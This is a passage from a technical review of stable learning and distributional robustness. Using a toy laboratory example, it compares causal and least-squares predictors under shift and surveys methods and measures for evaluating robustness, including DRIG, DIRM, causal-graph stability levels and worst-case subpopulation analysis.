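Simply minimising the risk difference would be a mistake. Suppose exposure has variance 3 in the first place and 1 in the second, while τ is 1 in the first and 3 in the second. For weights a₁ and a₂, the difference is

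2(1 − a₁ − a₂)² − 2a₂².

A large enough weight on the reading makes this as negative as we like, because it makes the predictor terrible in the second laboratory. The flat point is a saddle at (1, 0), the causal predictor. Berarducci and colleagues turn the saddle into a bowl by replacing the negative eigenvalues of G_Δ with their absolute values. Calling the new matrix G⁺, they minimise

(R₁ + R₂)/2 + (γ/2)(β − β*)ᵀG⁺(β − β*).

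This is pooled least squares when γ = 0, and it moves towards β* as γ grows.

The objective equals the worst-case risk over all distributions whose second moments stay within an upper limit. This limit is the average of the second moments in the two training environments, plus a term that grows with γ. The equality holds because the risk of a linear predictor is the mean square of Y − β·X, a linear combination of the variables, so limiting the second moments also limits the risk. A normal distribution with the largest allowed second moments reaches the limit on the risk.

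The extra part adds nothing to the risk of β*, so the worst-case risk of β* is the same for every γ. For any predictor with a nonzero penalty, the worst-case risk grows without limit as γ increases. The minimax result for the causal predictor follows the same pattern, but β* comes from the moments of two data sets and may have no causal meaning.

For β* to equal the causal coefficients, which we can call β_c, Berarducci and colleagues need three further conditions:

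- The mean of Y given its direct causes is linear and the same in every environment.
- The average product of each input with the causal predictor's error is the same in every environment. They call this inner-product invariance.
- G_Δ is invertible, so the environments differ enough in every direction.

The proof uses inner-product invariance, which gives E[XY] = E[XXᵀ]β_c + c in both environments, with the same vector c. Subtracting one equation from the other removes c and leaves Z_Δ = G_Δ β_c, so β_c is the only solution.

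Inner-product invariance allows the inputs to include an effect of Y. In the laboratory example, the causal predictor's error is ε, and its average product with the reading X2 is Var ε. This biases least squares, but the bias term is the same in both places, so it cancels in the subtraction.

The condition can fail even if the average effect of exposure never changes. If the two laboratories stay the same but Var ε is 1 in the first and 4 in the second, the average product with the reading changes from 1 to 4, and β* moves from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.6). The robust limit then puts more weight on the reading than on the cause. This is reasonable for prediction, since much of what differs between the laboratories is illness that exposure doesn't explain but the reading reflects.

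Berarducci and colleagues find a similar gap in a simulation with a hidden common cause, where the second environment also shifts Y directly. In the limit, their method gives coefficients of about (0.44, −0.92), while the causal coefficients are (1, 0).

They choose γ by cross-validation, picking the value with the lowest penalty on held-out data. In both simulations where the limit is causal, this selects 30, the largest value they tried. A large value is expected because the penalty measures distance from β*, and a larger γ brings the predictor closer to it. Without sampling error, the procedure would always choose the maximum. As with PULSE, the choice therefore depends on how precisely the data determine the limit, not on how strong future shifts will be. Even a rough idea of that strength seems a better basis for choosing γ.

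### Synthetic environments

The methods so far need either several environments or an anchor. Yang and colleagues ask what a single environment can reveal. They assume that

Y = g₀(X) + ε,

where g₀ is the causal prediction function and ε is independent of g₀(X). The inputs may include effects of Y, as long as g₀ doesn't use them.

Under this assumption, the causal predictor's mean squared error is the same whether its prediction is high or low. A predictor that uses an effect of Y may lack this property. To check for it, Yang and colleagues create synthetic environments by reweighting the training cases according to their predicted values, for example by keeping only the cases with predictions in the lowest fifth. A predictor has the same risk in all these environments exactly when its mean squared error doesn't depend on its prediction.

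It is enough to check the environments that keep only predictions up to some threshold s. With g as the predictor and R as its squared error on a case, the penalty is the average over s of

(E[R · 1{g(X) ≤ s}] − E[R] · P(g(X) ≤ s))²,

where 1{...} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and s follows the distribution of the predictions themselves. The method minimises the ordinary risk plus λ times this penalty.

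For a fixed λ, this objective is again a kind of worst-case risk. The adversary can reweight cases by the rank of their prediction but incurs a penalty when the weights change steeply with rank, and a larger λ weakens this penalty. When λ is large, the worst-case weights may be negative, which is impossible for a real distribution, so the objective is then only an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The reweighting never changes P(Y | X), so the guarantee covers only covariate shift.

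As λ grows, the method approaches the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose error doesn't depend on their prediction. That predictor is the causal predictor g₀ if every such predictor g is uncorrelated with ε, a condition that Yang and colleagues call orthogonality. The risk of g is then Var ε + E[(g(X) − g₀(X))²], which is lowest at g = g₀. But we can't test orthogonality with data from one environment.

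The condition fails in the laboratory example if all the noise is normal. The least-squares error, (ε − η)/2, is then independent of both inputs, so its size can't depend on the prediction. Least squares therefore has zero penalty and half the causal predictor's risk, so the method returns it for every λ. More generally, Yang and colleagues show that their method can't improve on least squares when the inputs and the outcome are jointly normal.

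Their main linear simulation therefore uses noise that clusters around two values. The outcome is Y = 2X1 + ε, and X2 is an effect of Y. The table gives the mean squared errors of predictors trained on 2,000 cases.

| Method | No shift | Effect of Y on X2 reversed | Effect doubled, noise in X2 tripled | Effect reversed and doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.86 | 9.17 | 8.93 | 13.86 |
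| Synthetic environments, λ = 10⁶ | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Causal predictor | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 |

These test shifts change how X2 responds to Y, so they change P(Y | X) and the worst-case guarantee does not apply to them. The method withstands them because it has recovered the true model almost exactly. This result is the clearest support here for Cui and Zhang's claim, since finding the true model protects the predictor against shifts that the training objective did not cover.

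Recovery is harder with a flexible model. In a second simulation, a neural network estimated a nonlinear g₀ from inputs that mixed a cause and an effect of Y. Its root-mean-square distance from g₀ fell from 0.70 without the penalty to 0.41 at λ = 100, then rose to 0.80 at λ = 10,000. The λ that gave the lowest error also depended on the shift. It was 100 when the noise in the effect tripled and 5,000 when the effect was reversed and doubled. In the latter case the error was still 2.30, compared with 5.01 without the penalty and about 1 for the causal predictor.

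If several environments are available, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty separately in each and average the results. Differences between environments can then replace the orthogonality condition, and this can work even with normal noise. In the laboratory example, a predictor's error doesn't depend on its prediction when

(a₁ + a₂)(1 − a₁ − a₂) + a₂(1 − a₂) − a₂²τ = 0.

For one value of τ, a curve of predictors satisfies this equation, including least squares. If a predictor must satisfy it for two different values of τ, subtracting one equation from the other gives a₂ = 0. The only predictors left are the causal one and the one that always outputs zero, which the method excludes because its predictions don't vary.

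Yang and colleagues also add their penalty to the DRIG objective. For linear predictors in DRIG's setting, with γ at least 1, the combined objective is an upper bound on both DRIG's worst-case risk and the regularised worst-case risk from reweighting by prediction. It therefore covers some shifts that change P(Y | X) as well as some that change only P(X). The combined objective can also train a nonlinear predictor, but the bound on DRIG's worst-case risk is then not guaranteed, because its proof requires that more noise in every direction increases the squared error, which may not be true for a nonlinear predictor.

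## When do the two goals conflict?

In the laboratory example, least squares has a risk of (1 + τ)/4, where τ is the variance of the laboratory's error. The causal predictor has a risk of 1 for every τ, so its risk is lower than that of least squares only when τ exceeds 3.

Predictors that put less weight on the reading are harder still to beat. With weight b, the break-even point is τ = 2/b − 1, which is 7 for b = 0.25 and 19 for b = 0.1. Averaging over laboratories also favours least squares, because its risk is linear in τ. If nine laboratories in ten have τ = 1 and the tenth has τ = 9, least squares has an average risk of 0.7, but a risk of 2.5 at the tenth.

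The usual reply is that nobody knows how large the shifts will be. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, study unbounded shifts because limits are hard to specify and failures in fields such as medicine have serious consequences. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, regard shifts of arbitrary strength and direction as unrealistic in real data. The example suggests weighing the two possible mistakes. Suppose we expect τ to stay below 3 and choose b = 0.25. If we are right, our risk is at least 0.25 lower than the causal predictor's. If τ turns out to be 20, our risk is 1.81, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

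### A changed mechanism

The minimax result that Bühlmann reviews excludes environments that act directly on Y or change its mechanism. Suppose everyone in a new town takes an antidote, so exposure to the toxin no longer affects illness and Y = ε. The causal predictor still uses X1 as its prediction, and its risk rises from 1 to 2. The risk of least squares is 0.75 if the laboratory is as precise as in training.

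Least squares does better because the reading measures the illness itself, so it reflects any change in severity, whatever the reason. If the effect of exposure changes from 1 to c, the causal predictor's risk is 1 + (1 − c)², while that of least squares is

((1 − c)² + 1 + τ)/4.

With c = 0, the break-even value of τ rises from 3 to 6. Acting directly on Y has a similar effect. If an epidemic adds 2 units to everyone's severity, the causal predictor has a risk of 5, compared with 1.5 for least squares.

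In the town with the antidote, the old causal predictor is no longer the true model. The new true model always predicts zero, which gives a risk of 1, still higher than 0.75. Stable learning avoids this problem only by assuming that the relation between Y and the stable inputs is fixed. That assumption is easier to defend for the chemistry of a toxin than for the way income affects medical care.

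### Hidden causes

In the DRIG example with a hidden variable, least squares predicted better than the causal coefficient when nothing shifted, even though the input was not an effect of Y. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) argues that robustness and learning a causal model can be different goals when an unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the outcome.

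Suppose there is no laboratory reading, and poor housing, H, increases both exposure to the toxin and the severity of illness. Nobody has recorded H. Let

- X = H + U
- Y = X + H + ε,

where H, U and ε are independent and each has variance 1. Raising exposure by one unit raises severity by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. Least squares gives 1.5, because high exposure is also a sign of poor housing. The table shows the risks of these two coefficients and of a third.

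| Coefficient on X | No shift | Extra exposure with variance 9, unrelated to housing | Variance of H rises to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal) | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 1.5 (least squares) | 1.5 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 2 |

The causal coefficient is safe when exposure changes but very unsafe when housing does. A coefficient of 2 is safe when housing changes, because the prediction 2X contains the same 2H term as Y, but it is unsafe when exposure changes. If either shift may happen, least squares has the lowest worst-case risk of the three, and no coefficient can bring that risk below about 3.6.

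Bellot and van der Schaar's method, derivative invariant risk minimisation (DIRM), covers the range between least squares and a more invariant solution. It minimises

average loss + λ × (variance across environments of the loss gradient).

The penalty relies on the assumption that the gradient at the causal coefficients is the same in every environment. In the linear case, this assumption is the inner-product invariance of Berarducci and colleagues.

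DIRM's solution for large λ depends on how the training environments differ. In the housing example, the coefficient approaches 1 if the environments differ in the variance of U, and 2 if they differ in the variance of H. Each limit is robust to the kind of change seen in training, but only one is causal. Bellot and van der Schaar acknowledge that DIRM generally does not protect against shifts unlike those in the training data.

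They also report a simulation with causal coefficients (0, 1). DIRM's gradient condition estimated them as (0.01, 0.95), while ordinary training estimated (0.91, −1.02). This result is hard to assess because the confounder's two effects on Y cancel exactly in the published equations, which would make Y always zero. The estimates presumably come from a different version of the simulation.

The conflict disappears if someone records the confounder. With H as an input, the predictor X + H has a risk of 1 in every column of the table.

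### What a causal graph can guarantee

Subbaswamy and colleagues provide a way to work out which inputs a predictor can safely use, given a causal graph. The analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effect and marks the arrows that may change between environments as unstable. The distribution of Y given some inputs is then stable if two conditions hold:

- The mechanism that generates Y does not change.
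- No association between those inputs and Y passes through an unstable arrow.

One example concerns chest X-rays. Hospital departments differ in how often their patients have pneumonia and in how they orient and colour their images. A model can therefore use an image's style to guess the department, and then use the department to estimate the chance of pneumonia. The guess becomes unreliable when a department changes its style. If the model also has the department as an input, style adds no information about the department, and the prediction is stable.

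For cases where the unstable input is harder to neutralise, Subbaswamy and colleagues distinguish three levels of stable distribution. Suppose a model is used to diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. At one hospital, 10% of patients have sepsis, and doctors order a blood test for 80% of those patients but only 20% of the others. The test is positive for 90% of tested patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. Doctors at other hospitals may order tests differently.

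The table shows the predicted probability of sepsis under three approaches.

| Patient's record | Ordinary training | Ignore the test completely (level 1) | Ignore only the decision to test (level 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Positive test | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Negative test | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Level 1 consists of ordinary conditional distributions that use only some of the inputs. They must leave out the test result as well as the decision to test, because anyone who knows the result also knows that a doctor ordered the test.

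Level 2 uses interventional distributions, which describe what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. Here, its predictions would be correct in a hospital that tested patients at random. They use the medical information in the test result but ignore the doctor's suspicion. In the first hospital that suspicion is informative, so the true probability after a positive test is 0.80, not 0.50.

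Level 3 uses counterfactual distributions, which can replace one unstable arrow while keeping the other arrows into the same variable. For example, it can give the predictions that would be best under a different policy for ordering tests.

Every level 1 distribution can also be written as a level 2 distribution, and every level 2 distribution as a level 3 one, so if no stable distribution exists at level 3, none exists at all. Higher-level distributions usually allow more accurate predictions but are harder to learn. A level 1 distribution can be learned from training data alone. Hidden confounding can make a level 2 distribution impossible to estimate, and learning a level 3 distribution also requires assumptions about the form of the mechanisms, such as linearity.

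#### Invariant predictors and the worst case

An invariant predictor need not be the most robust one, even if the unstable mechanism can change without limit. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove this for classification with a bounded loss, when the mechanism of one input may shift. The best predictor for one of the possible environments also has the lowest worst-case risk over all of them. The same is true in the laboratory example when τ has an upper limit, because the most robust predictor is least squares from the least precise laboratory.

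For sepsis, the environment to train for would be a hospital with the least favourable testing policy. That policy generally isn't random testing, so the level 2 predictor generally isn't minimax optimal, whereas a level 3 predictor is. This doesn't contradict the result for causal coefficients, which relies on the inputs and the squared error being unbounded.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the levels on records of 278,947 emergency visits, of which 2.3% involved sepsis. They assumed a causal graph and simulated a hundred other hospitals by reweighting the test data to match different policies for ordering tests. They evaluated the models with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

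All three stable models beat ordinary training when the ordering policy moved far enough from the original. The level 3 model had the lowest worst-case error and performed almost equally well everywhere. But its worst case was only slightly better than the level 2 model's, and the level 2 model did noticeably better in hospitals where doctors were more likely to test patients with sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that level 2 may be preferable on average for these data. Under the log loss, which has no upper bound, the level 3 model was worse than the level 2 model throughout.

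This is good evidence that the predictor that performs best on average can differ from the one that performs best in the worst case. But the simulated hospitals differed only in the way the assumed graph allowed. With a real hospital, a missing or reversed arrow in the graph could make an unstable distribution look stable, and specifying every arrow is difficult when there are many variables.

### Robust training that adds spurious inputs

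In the cases so far, the true model has been the wrong choice for robustness. Training for robustness can also move a predictor away from the true model when ordinary training would have found it.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows this conflict for adversarial training of a linear model. In its setup, the outcome Y depends only on "core" inputs. The spurious inputs are correlated with the core inputs but add no information about Y once the core inputs are known, so ordinary least squares with unlimited data gives the spurious inputs no weight.

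An adversary may now change each case's inputs by up to ε. The worst-case error on a case with weights θ is

|Y − θ·X| + ε‖θ‖,

where the meaning of ‖θ‖ depends on how we measure the adversary's changes:

- If ε limits the total change across inputs (ℓ1), ‖θ‖ is the largest weight.
- If ε limits the straight-line distance (ℓ2), ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights.
- If ε limits the change in each input separately (ℓ∞), ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights.

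Suppose a spurious input is almost a copy of a core input. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give nearly the same predictions. But splitting the weight reduces ‖θ‖ from 1 to 0.5 for ℓ1 perturbations and to 0.71 for ℓ2, so adversarial training will use the spurious input. For ℓ∞ perturbations, splitting the weight leaves ‖θ‖ at 1, so it has no benefit unless the spurious input has a larger scale. For example, if its values are three times as large, weights of (0.5, 0.17) give the same predictions and reduce ‖θ‖ to 0.67.

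Liu and colleagues' stable adversarial training avoids this problem by heavily penalizing the adversary for changing the core inputs, but it must first learn which inputs are core.

#### Evidence from image classifiers

To test the theory, Moayeri and colleagues used twenty adversarially trained networks, covering two sizes of ResNet, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, and five values of ε for each. One test used ImageNet-9, a set of images with replaced backgrounds. They compared accuracy when the new background came from another image of the same class with accuracy when it came from a random class.

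Random backgrounds reduced accuracy more in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks than in networks with ordinary training. The larger ResNet lost 18.9% of its accuracy on these backgrounds after the strongest ℓ2 training, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training. In a second test, on birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, all the ℓ2 networks and 60% of the ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background didn't match the bird.

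Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal images, from 75.8% to 56.1% for the network with the 18.9% drop. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided accuracy on shifted images by accuracy on normal ones. Adversarial training left this ratio about the same for images with noise or blur, which affect the object and the background alike, but lowered it for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken in people's homes. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so backgrounds may not explain the whole decrease, but the ImageNet-9 result doesn't have this problem.

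They also found the reverse effect. When they tinted both training and test images red or green according to class, networks with ordinary training resisted attacks better the more reliably the tint indicated the class. A spurious input can thus help against an adversary as long as it stays correlated with the outcome.

#### When perturbations help instead

Later work also finds a conflict, but under narrower conditions. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares 55 ImageNet models and reports a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. It also finds that pre-training on more data, or without labels, considerably improves natural robustness, so the choice of training data may matter as much as the trade-off.

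In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) identify cases where ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose a core feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label. A spurious feature has the same size but points toward the correct label in only 70% of cases, so its average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A perturbation that moves both features 0.2 away from the correct label reduces their averages to 0.8 and 0.2, so the core feature loses a fifth of its signal while the spurious feature loses half.

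If the spurious feature indicates the correct class in 95% of cases, its average falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and this advantage almost disappears. Wang and colleagues find that ℓ∞ perturbations still help with such strongly biased data when the core feature separates the classes more clearly than the spurious one. They analyze data perturbed once, using a classifier trained on clean data, but full adversarial training gave similar results in their simulations. Those simulations used normally distributed features, so it is still unclear how often these conditions hold for real images.

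In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) report a more encouraging result on a different question. They trained networks on several domains and found that resistance to adversarial attacks carried over to a domain the networks had not seen. The result shows that adversarial robustness can survive a natural shift, but not that adversarial training makes predictions more accurate after the shift.

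### When the data determine neither predictor

The calculations so far assume that we know both the true model and the possible shifts. Kostin and colleagues study what is possible when the training environments don't provide enough information to find either the true model or the most robust predictor.

They assume that

- X = A + η
- Y = β*·X + ξ,

where only the shift A changes between environments, and the noise terms η and ξ may be correlated. Training data reveal β* only in directions in which A has varied. If future shifts stay within those directions, methods such as anchor regression can still find the most robust predictor. If shifts may occur in new directions, the data usually determine neither that predictor nor the true model.

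To see why, suppose the training data come from two towns that differ only in their patients' average exposure to the toxin, and both laboratories have τ = 3. When exposure rises by one unit, severity and the laboratory's reading also rise by one unit. We can therefore infer that the true coefficients on exposure and the reading sum to 1, but not what each one is. Coefficients of (1, 0) fit the data, and so do coefficients of (0, 1), with suitably correlated noise.

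Kostin and colleagues respond by taking the worst case over every model that fits the training data and every permitted shift under that model. They call the result the worst-case robust risk. It would be infinite if the coefficients could be arbitrarily large, so the analyst has to limit the length of the coefficient vector. In the example, a limit of 1 leaves every pair from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

Now suppose average exposure in a new town may differ by any amount, which forces the predictor's weights to sum to 1. Suppose also that exposure and the reading may shift by equal amounts in opposite directions, which never happened in training. The table gives the worst-case robust risk for different strengths of this new shift, where strength is the shift's mean squared length.

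| Weights on exposure, reading | No new shift | Strength 1 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 (least squares) | 0.75 | 1.88 | 5.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1, 0 (causal) | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Anchor regression gives the same weights as least squares here, whatever its penalty. With equal weights, the prediction doesn't respond to the new shift, because the shift moves exposure and the reading in opposite directions and the effects cancel. Kostin and colleagues describe this as abstaining in the unseen direction. Equal weights are the best choice for shifts of strength 1 or more. For weaker shifts, the best weights lie between the least-squares weights and equal weights.

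Abstaining achieves the lowest risk possible with the same data and assumptions, but the true outcome may still respond to the new shift. That risk therefore grows in proportion to the shift's strength, by 0.5 per unit in this example. Kostin and colleagues also found that robust methods lost their advantage over least squares in gene-expression data once the test set included new directions of shift.

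The causal predictor does worst in the table because the calculation allows that the reading might cause the illness. Anyone who knows how a laboratory works can exclude that possibility, and the causal predictor's worst-case risk then returns to 1, the lowest of the three at strength 4. Data from a third town whose laboratory reads too high would also rule out that the reading causes the illness, because the reading would change there without any change in severity.

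## How are robustness and stability measured?

The examples so far used formulas for a predictor's risk in every environment. With real data, an analyst has test cases from only one or a few environments. How the analyst chooses to summarise the errors on those cases can determine which predictor looks best.

### Errors across several environments

Kuang and colleagues use two summaries. If a predictor has error Rₑ in environment e, and there are m test environments, then

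average error = (1/m) Σₑ Rₑ

stability error = √( Σₑ (Rₑ − average error)² / (m − 1) ).

They want both to be small. A third summary, the worst-environment error, is the largest Rₑ and is closer to worst-case risk. The table gives all three for four predictors in the laboratory example, tested in laboratories with τ = 1, 4 and 9.

| Predictor | τ = 1 | τ = 4 | τ = 9 | Average error | Stability error | Worst-environment error |
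|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares from training, b = 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 2.50 |
| b = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Causal predictor, b = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always zero | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The predictor that always outputs zero has a perfect stability error but the highest average error, so zero spread does not imply accuracy or agreement with the true model. Stability error also ranks the causal predictor above the predictor with b = 0.1, even though the latter has lower risk in all three laboratories.

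Small differences in stability error may also be noise. With 200 test patients per laboratory and normally distributed noise, the causal predictor's measured risk has a standard error of 0.1. Its measured stability error will typically be around 0.1, although its true value is zero. That error is larger than the true spread of 0.04 for b = 0.1.

The choice of error measure can also change which predictor scores better. Shen and colleagues average the root-mean-square error over environments, which gives large errors less weight than averaging the squared error. Suppose the three laboratories had τ = 1, 1 and 8. Least squares would have an average squared error of 1.08, worse than the causal predictor's 1, but an average root-mean-square error of 0.97, which is better.

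### The worst subpopulation in one data set

Often there is only one test environment. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, look for trouble inside it. The analyst supplies a fixed predictor, a test set and three choices:

- the immutable variables Z, whose distribution must stay the same
- the mutable variables W, whose distribution given Z may change
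- a proportion p of the cases.

The method then finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss. In symbols, it computes

max over h of E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)] / p, with E[h(W, Z) | Z] = p for every value of Z.

Here h is the probability that a case enters the subpopulation, and μ(W, Z) is the expected loss given W and Z. Since h depends only on W and Z, the method can't select cases just because the predictor happened to be wrong about them.

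In the earlier sepsis example, doctors test 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of the others. If disease status is immutable and the decision to test is mutable, the worst cases for the two predictors that use the test result are patients with sepsis who were not tested and patients without sepsis who were. These patients make up a larger share of the worst-case subpopulation as it gets smaller. The predictor that ignores the test has the same loss whoever is tested. The table shows the resulting Brier scores, where lower is better.

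| Proportion p | Testing rate with sepsis, without sepsis | Ordinary training | Ignore only the decision to test | Ignore the test completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 20% | 0.041 | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 60%, 40% | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.090 |
| 0.2 | 0%, 100% | 0.154 | 0.104 | 0.090 |

Each of the three predictors is the best at one of these proportions, so a single worst-case figure is not very informative unless we have a reason for choosing that value of p.

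With many variables, the analyst has to estimate μ with a flexible model, whose errors could bias the result. Subbaswamy and colleagues correct for this by comparing the estimated losses with the actual losses on held-out cases. Their estimator's confidence intervals widen as p shrinks, because the estimate depends on fewer cases.

The method was checked on a sepsis model from one hospital, where doctors ordered a particular test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, the rate was 23%. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation with a 23% rate had p = 0.39, and the model's estimated accuracy on it was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one pair of hospitals, and p was chosen using the second hospital's testing rate.

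The choice of mutable variables matters as much as the proportion. The next table shows the method applied to the laboratory example, using only data with τ = 1 and assuming normal noise.

| What may change | Predictor | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure and reading (covariate shift) | Least squares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exposure and reading (covariate shift) | Causal | 1 | 1.43 | 2.12 |
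| Reading, given exposure and severity | Least squares | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| Reading, given exposure and severity | Causal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under covariate shift, least squares looks perfectly robust because its expected squared error is the same for every combination of inputs, but the causal predictor does badly on patients whose reading disagrees with their exposure. If only the reading can change, the causal predictor's error stays at 1 because it doesn't use the reading. The method therefore tests robustness to the shift that the analyst specifies, and the true model can score well or badly depending on that shift.

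Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that, like other forms of reweighting, it can't add situations missing from the data, so emergency department records can't show how a model would do in intensive care.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) studies a similar measure and warns that it may be too conservative when the variable that defines the subpopulations has a natural geometry. If age defines them, for instance, the worst subpopulation could contain only people aged 41, 58 and 73, a mix of patients no real hospital would have.

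### The worst change in a mechanism

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, raise the related objection that a plausible subpopulation size is often hard to choose. In their laboratory-testing example, the worst 20% corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The last row of the sepsis table describes the same absurd policy.

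Their alternative is to describe the change itself with a few parameters. The analyst supplies the predictor's losses on the training distribution, a model of the mechanism that may change, and a limit on the change. For a decision to test, the shifted probability could be

P(test | age, disease) = σ(η + δ₁ × disease + δ₀ × (1 − disease)),

where σ converts log-odds to a probability, η is the original log-odds for a patient of that age and disease status, and disease is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. The method computes the highest expected loss over the permitted values of δ₀ and δ₁.

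If each can be at most 1 in size, the worst policy in the sepsis example tests about 60% of patients with sepsis and 40% of the others, so the Brier scores are almost the same as in the middle row of the table. The advantage is that an analyst can ask doctors whether such testing rates are plausible. Under this limit, ignoring the test is the worst of the three choices, which illustrates Thams and colleagues' point that causally motivated predictors can be too conservative when shifts are bounded.

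One can estimate the loss for given values of δ₀ and δ₁ by reweighting each case by how much more or less likely its testing decision becomes. But a few cases may get very large weights, and finding the values that give the highest loss is hard in general. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function of the parameters. Existing algorithms can find the worst case of this function efficiently. In an image-classification task, this approach found shifts that were more damaging than those found by reweighting, and it took far less time.

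This measure also tests robustness. It requires knowing more about what may change than the previous measure does, but it gives a worst case that people can inspect and reject.

### The smallest damaging perturbation

The measures above fix the size of the shift and compute the loss. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the analyst instead supplies a predictor, a data set and an unacceptable level of loss r, and the method finds the smallest perturbation that raises the average loss to r.

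A perturbation can move a case from ẑ to z, change its weight from 1 to w, or do both. The cost is the average of

θ₁ × w × (squared distance from ẑ to z) + θ₂ × φ(w),

where the weights average 1 and φ(w) could be (w − 1)². The outcome can't move. Setting θ₁ to infinity allows only reweighting, and setting θ₂ to infinity allows only movement.

The earlier predictor has a loss of 1 on 90% of cases and 5 on the other 10%, for an average of 1.4. If we allow only reweighting and set θ₂ = 1, the smallest perturbation that raises its average loss to 2 has size 0.25. This is the earlier DRO calculation in reverse. For the predictor with a loss of 1.6 on every case, no reweighting can raise the average to 2.

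The next table gives the mean squared movement needed to raise the risk to 2.25 in the laboratory example. The starting data have τ = 1 and can only be moved (θ₁ = 1).

| Predictor | Both inputs may move | Only exposure may move | Only the reading may move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, b = 0.5 | 1.26 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| b = 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 35.3 |
| Causal predictor | 0.25 | 0.25 | Impossible |
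| Always zero | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

When both inputs can be perturbed, the predictors rank in almost the opposite order to the one stable learning aims for. The causal predictor is the easiest to damage, because changing the exposure without changing the severity breaks the true relation between them. The last column is more useful because it shows how little the predictor with b = 0.1 depends on the reading, but only someone who already distrusts the reading would know to check it.

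Blanchet and colleagues call their measure a stability criterion. In the terms of the 2019 tutorial it measures robustness, even though Cui co-wrote both.

One test of the measure used neural networks that predict whether people in California earn more than $50,000. Adversarial training did best when the measure's settings emphasised movement, while a method that gives more weight to cases with high losses did best when they emphasised reweighting. Each method did best against the kind of perturbation it trains against, which suggests that the measure works as intended. The test doesn't show how the networks would perform on data from another state.

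The version that moves one input at a time showed that the income model was very sensitive to the variable recording whether a person is American Indian. The model was 82% accurate overall, but only 72% accurate for the racial group where it did worst. Adversarial training that perturbed only the American Indian variable raised the lowest group accuracy more than training that perturbed all the racial variables.

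### The smallest shift that removes a coefficient

The same idea applies to parameters. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes the s-value of Gupta and Rothenhäusler, which takes the training distribution and a parameter θ and computes

s = max of exp(−KL(P ‖ P_train)) over distributions P with θ(P) = 0,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A value near 1 means that a small shift is enough to bring the parameter to zero, beyond which its sign could change.

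This tests whether a conclusion survives a shift, so it is closer to Yu's idea of stability than to predictive robustness. It doesn't test whether the conclusion matches the true model. In the laboratory example with normal noise, if any distribution is allowed, the s-value is 0.87 for the least-squares weight on exposure and 0.71 for the weight on the reading. The weight on exposure, the cause, is easier to remove than the weight on the reading, its unstable competitor, because the reading tells us more about severity when exposure is known than exposure does when the reading is known.

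### Checking agreement with the true model

The most direct check is a simulation, where the researcher has chosen the true coefficients. The coefficient error that Shen and colleagues report,

Σⱼ |estimated coefficient j − true coefficient j|,

is 1, 0.2, 0 and 1 for the four predictors in the first table, in the same order. Least squares and the predictor that always outputs zero are equally far from the true model by this measure, although their risks differ greatly when the laboratory is precise. Coefficient error therefore needs a prediction error beside it, just as stability error needs an average error.

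Outside simulations, experiments can help. Suppose an experimenter sets every input independently of the others and of the noise, with mean 0 and variance 1. For a linear predictor with coefficients bⱼ, when the true ones are βⱼ, the risk is

Var ε + Σⱼ (βⱼ − bⱼ)².

Prediction error then directly measures distance from the true model. If someone could assign exposures at random and replace the laboratory's readings with random numbers, the four predictors would have risks of 1.5, 1.02, 1 and 2.

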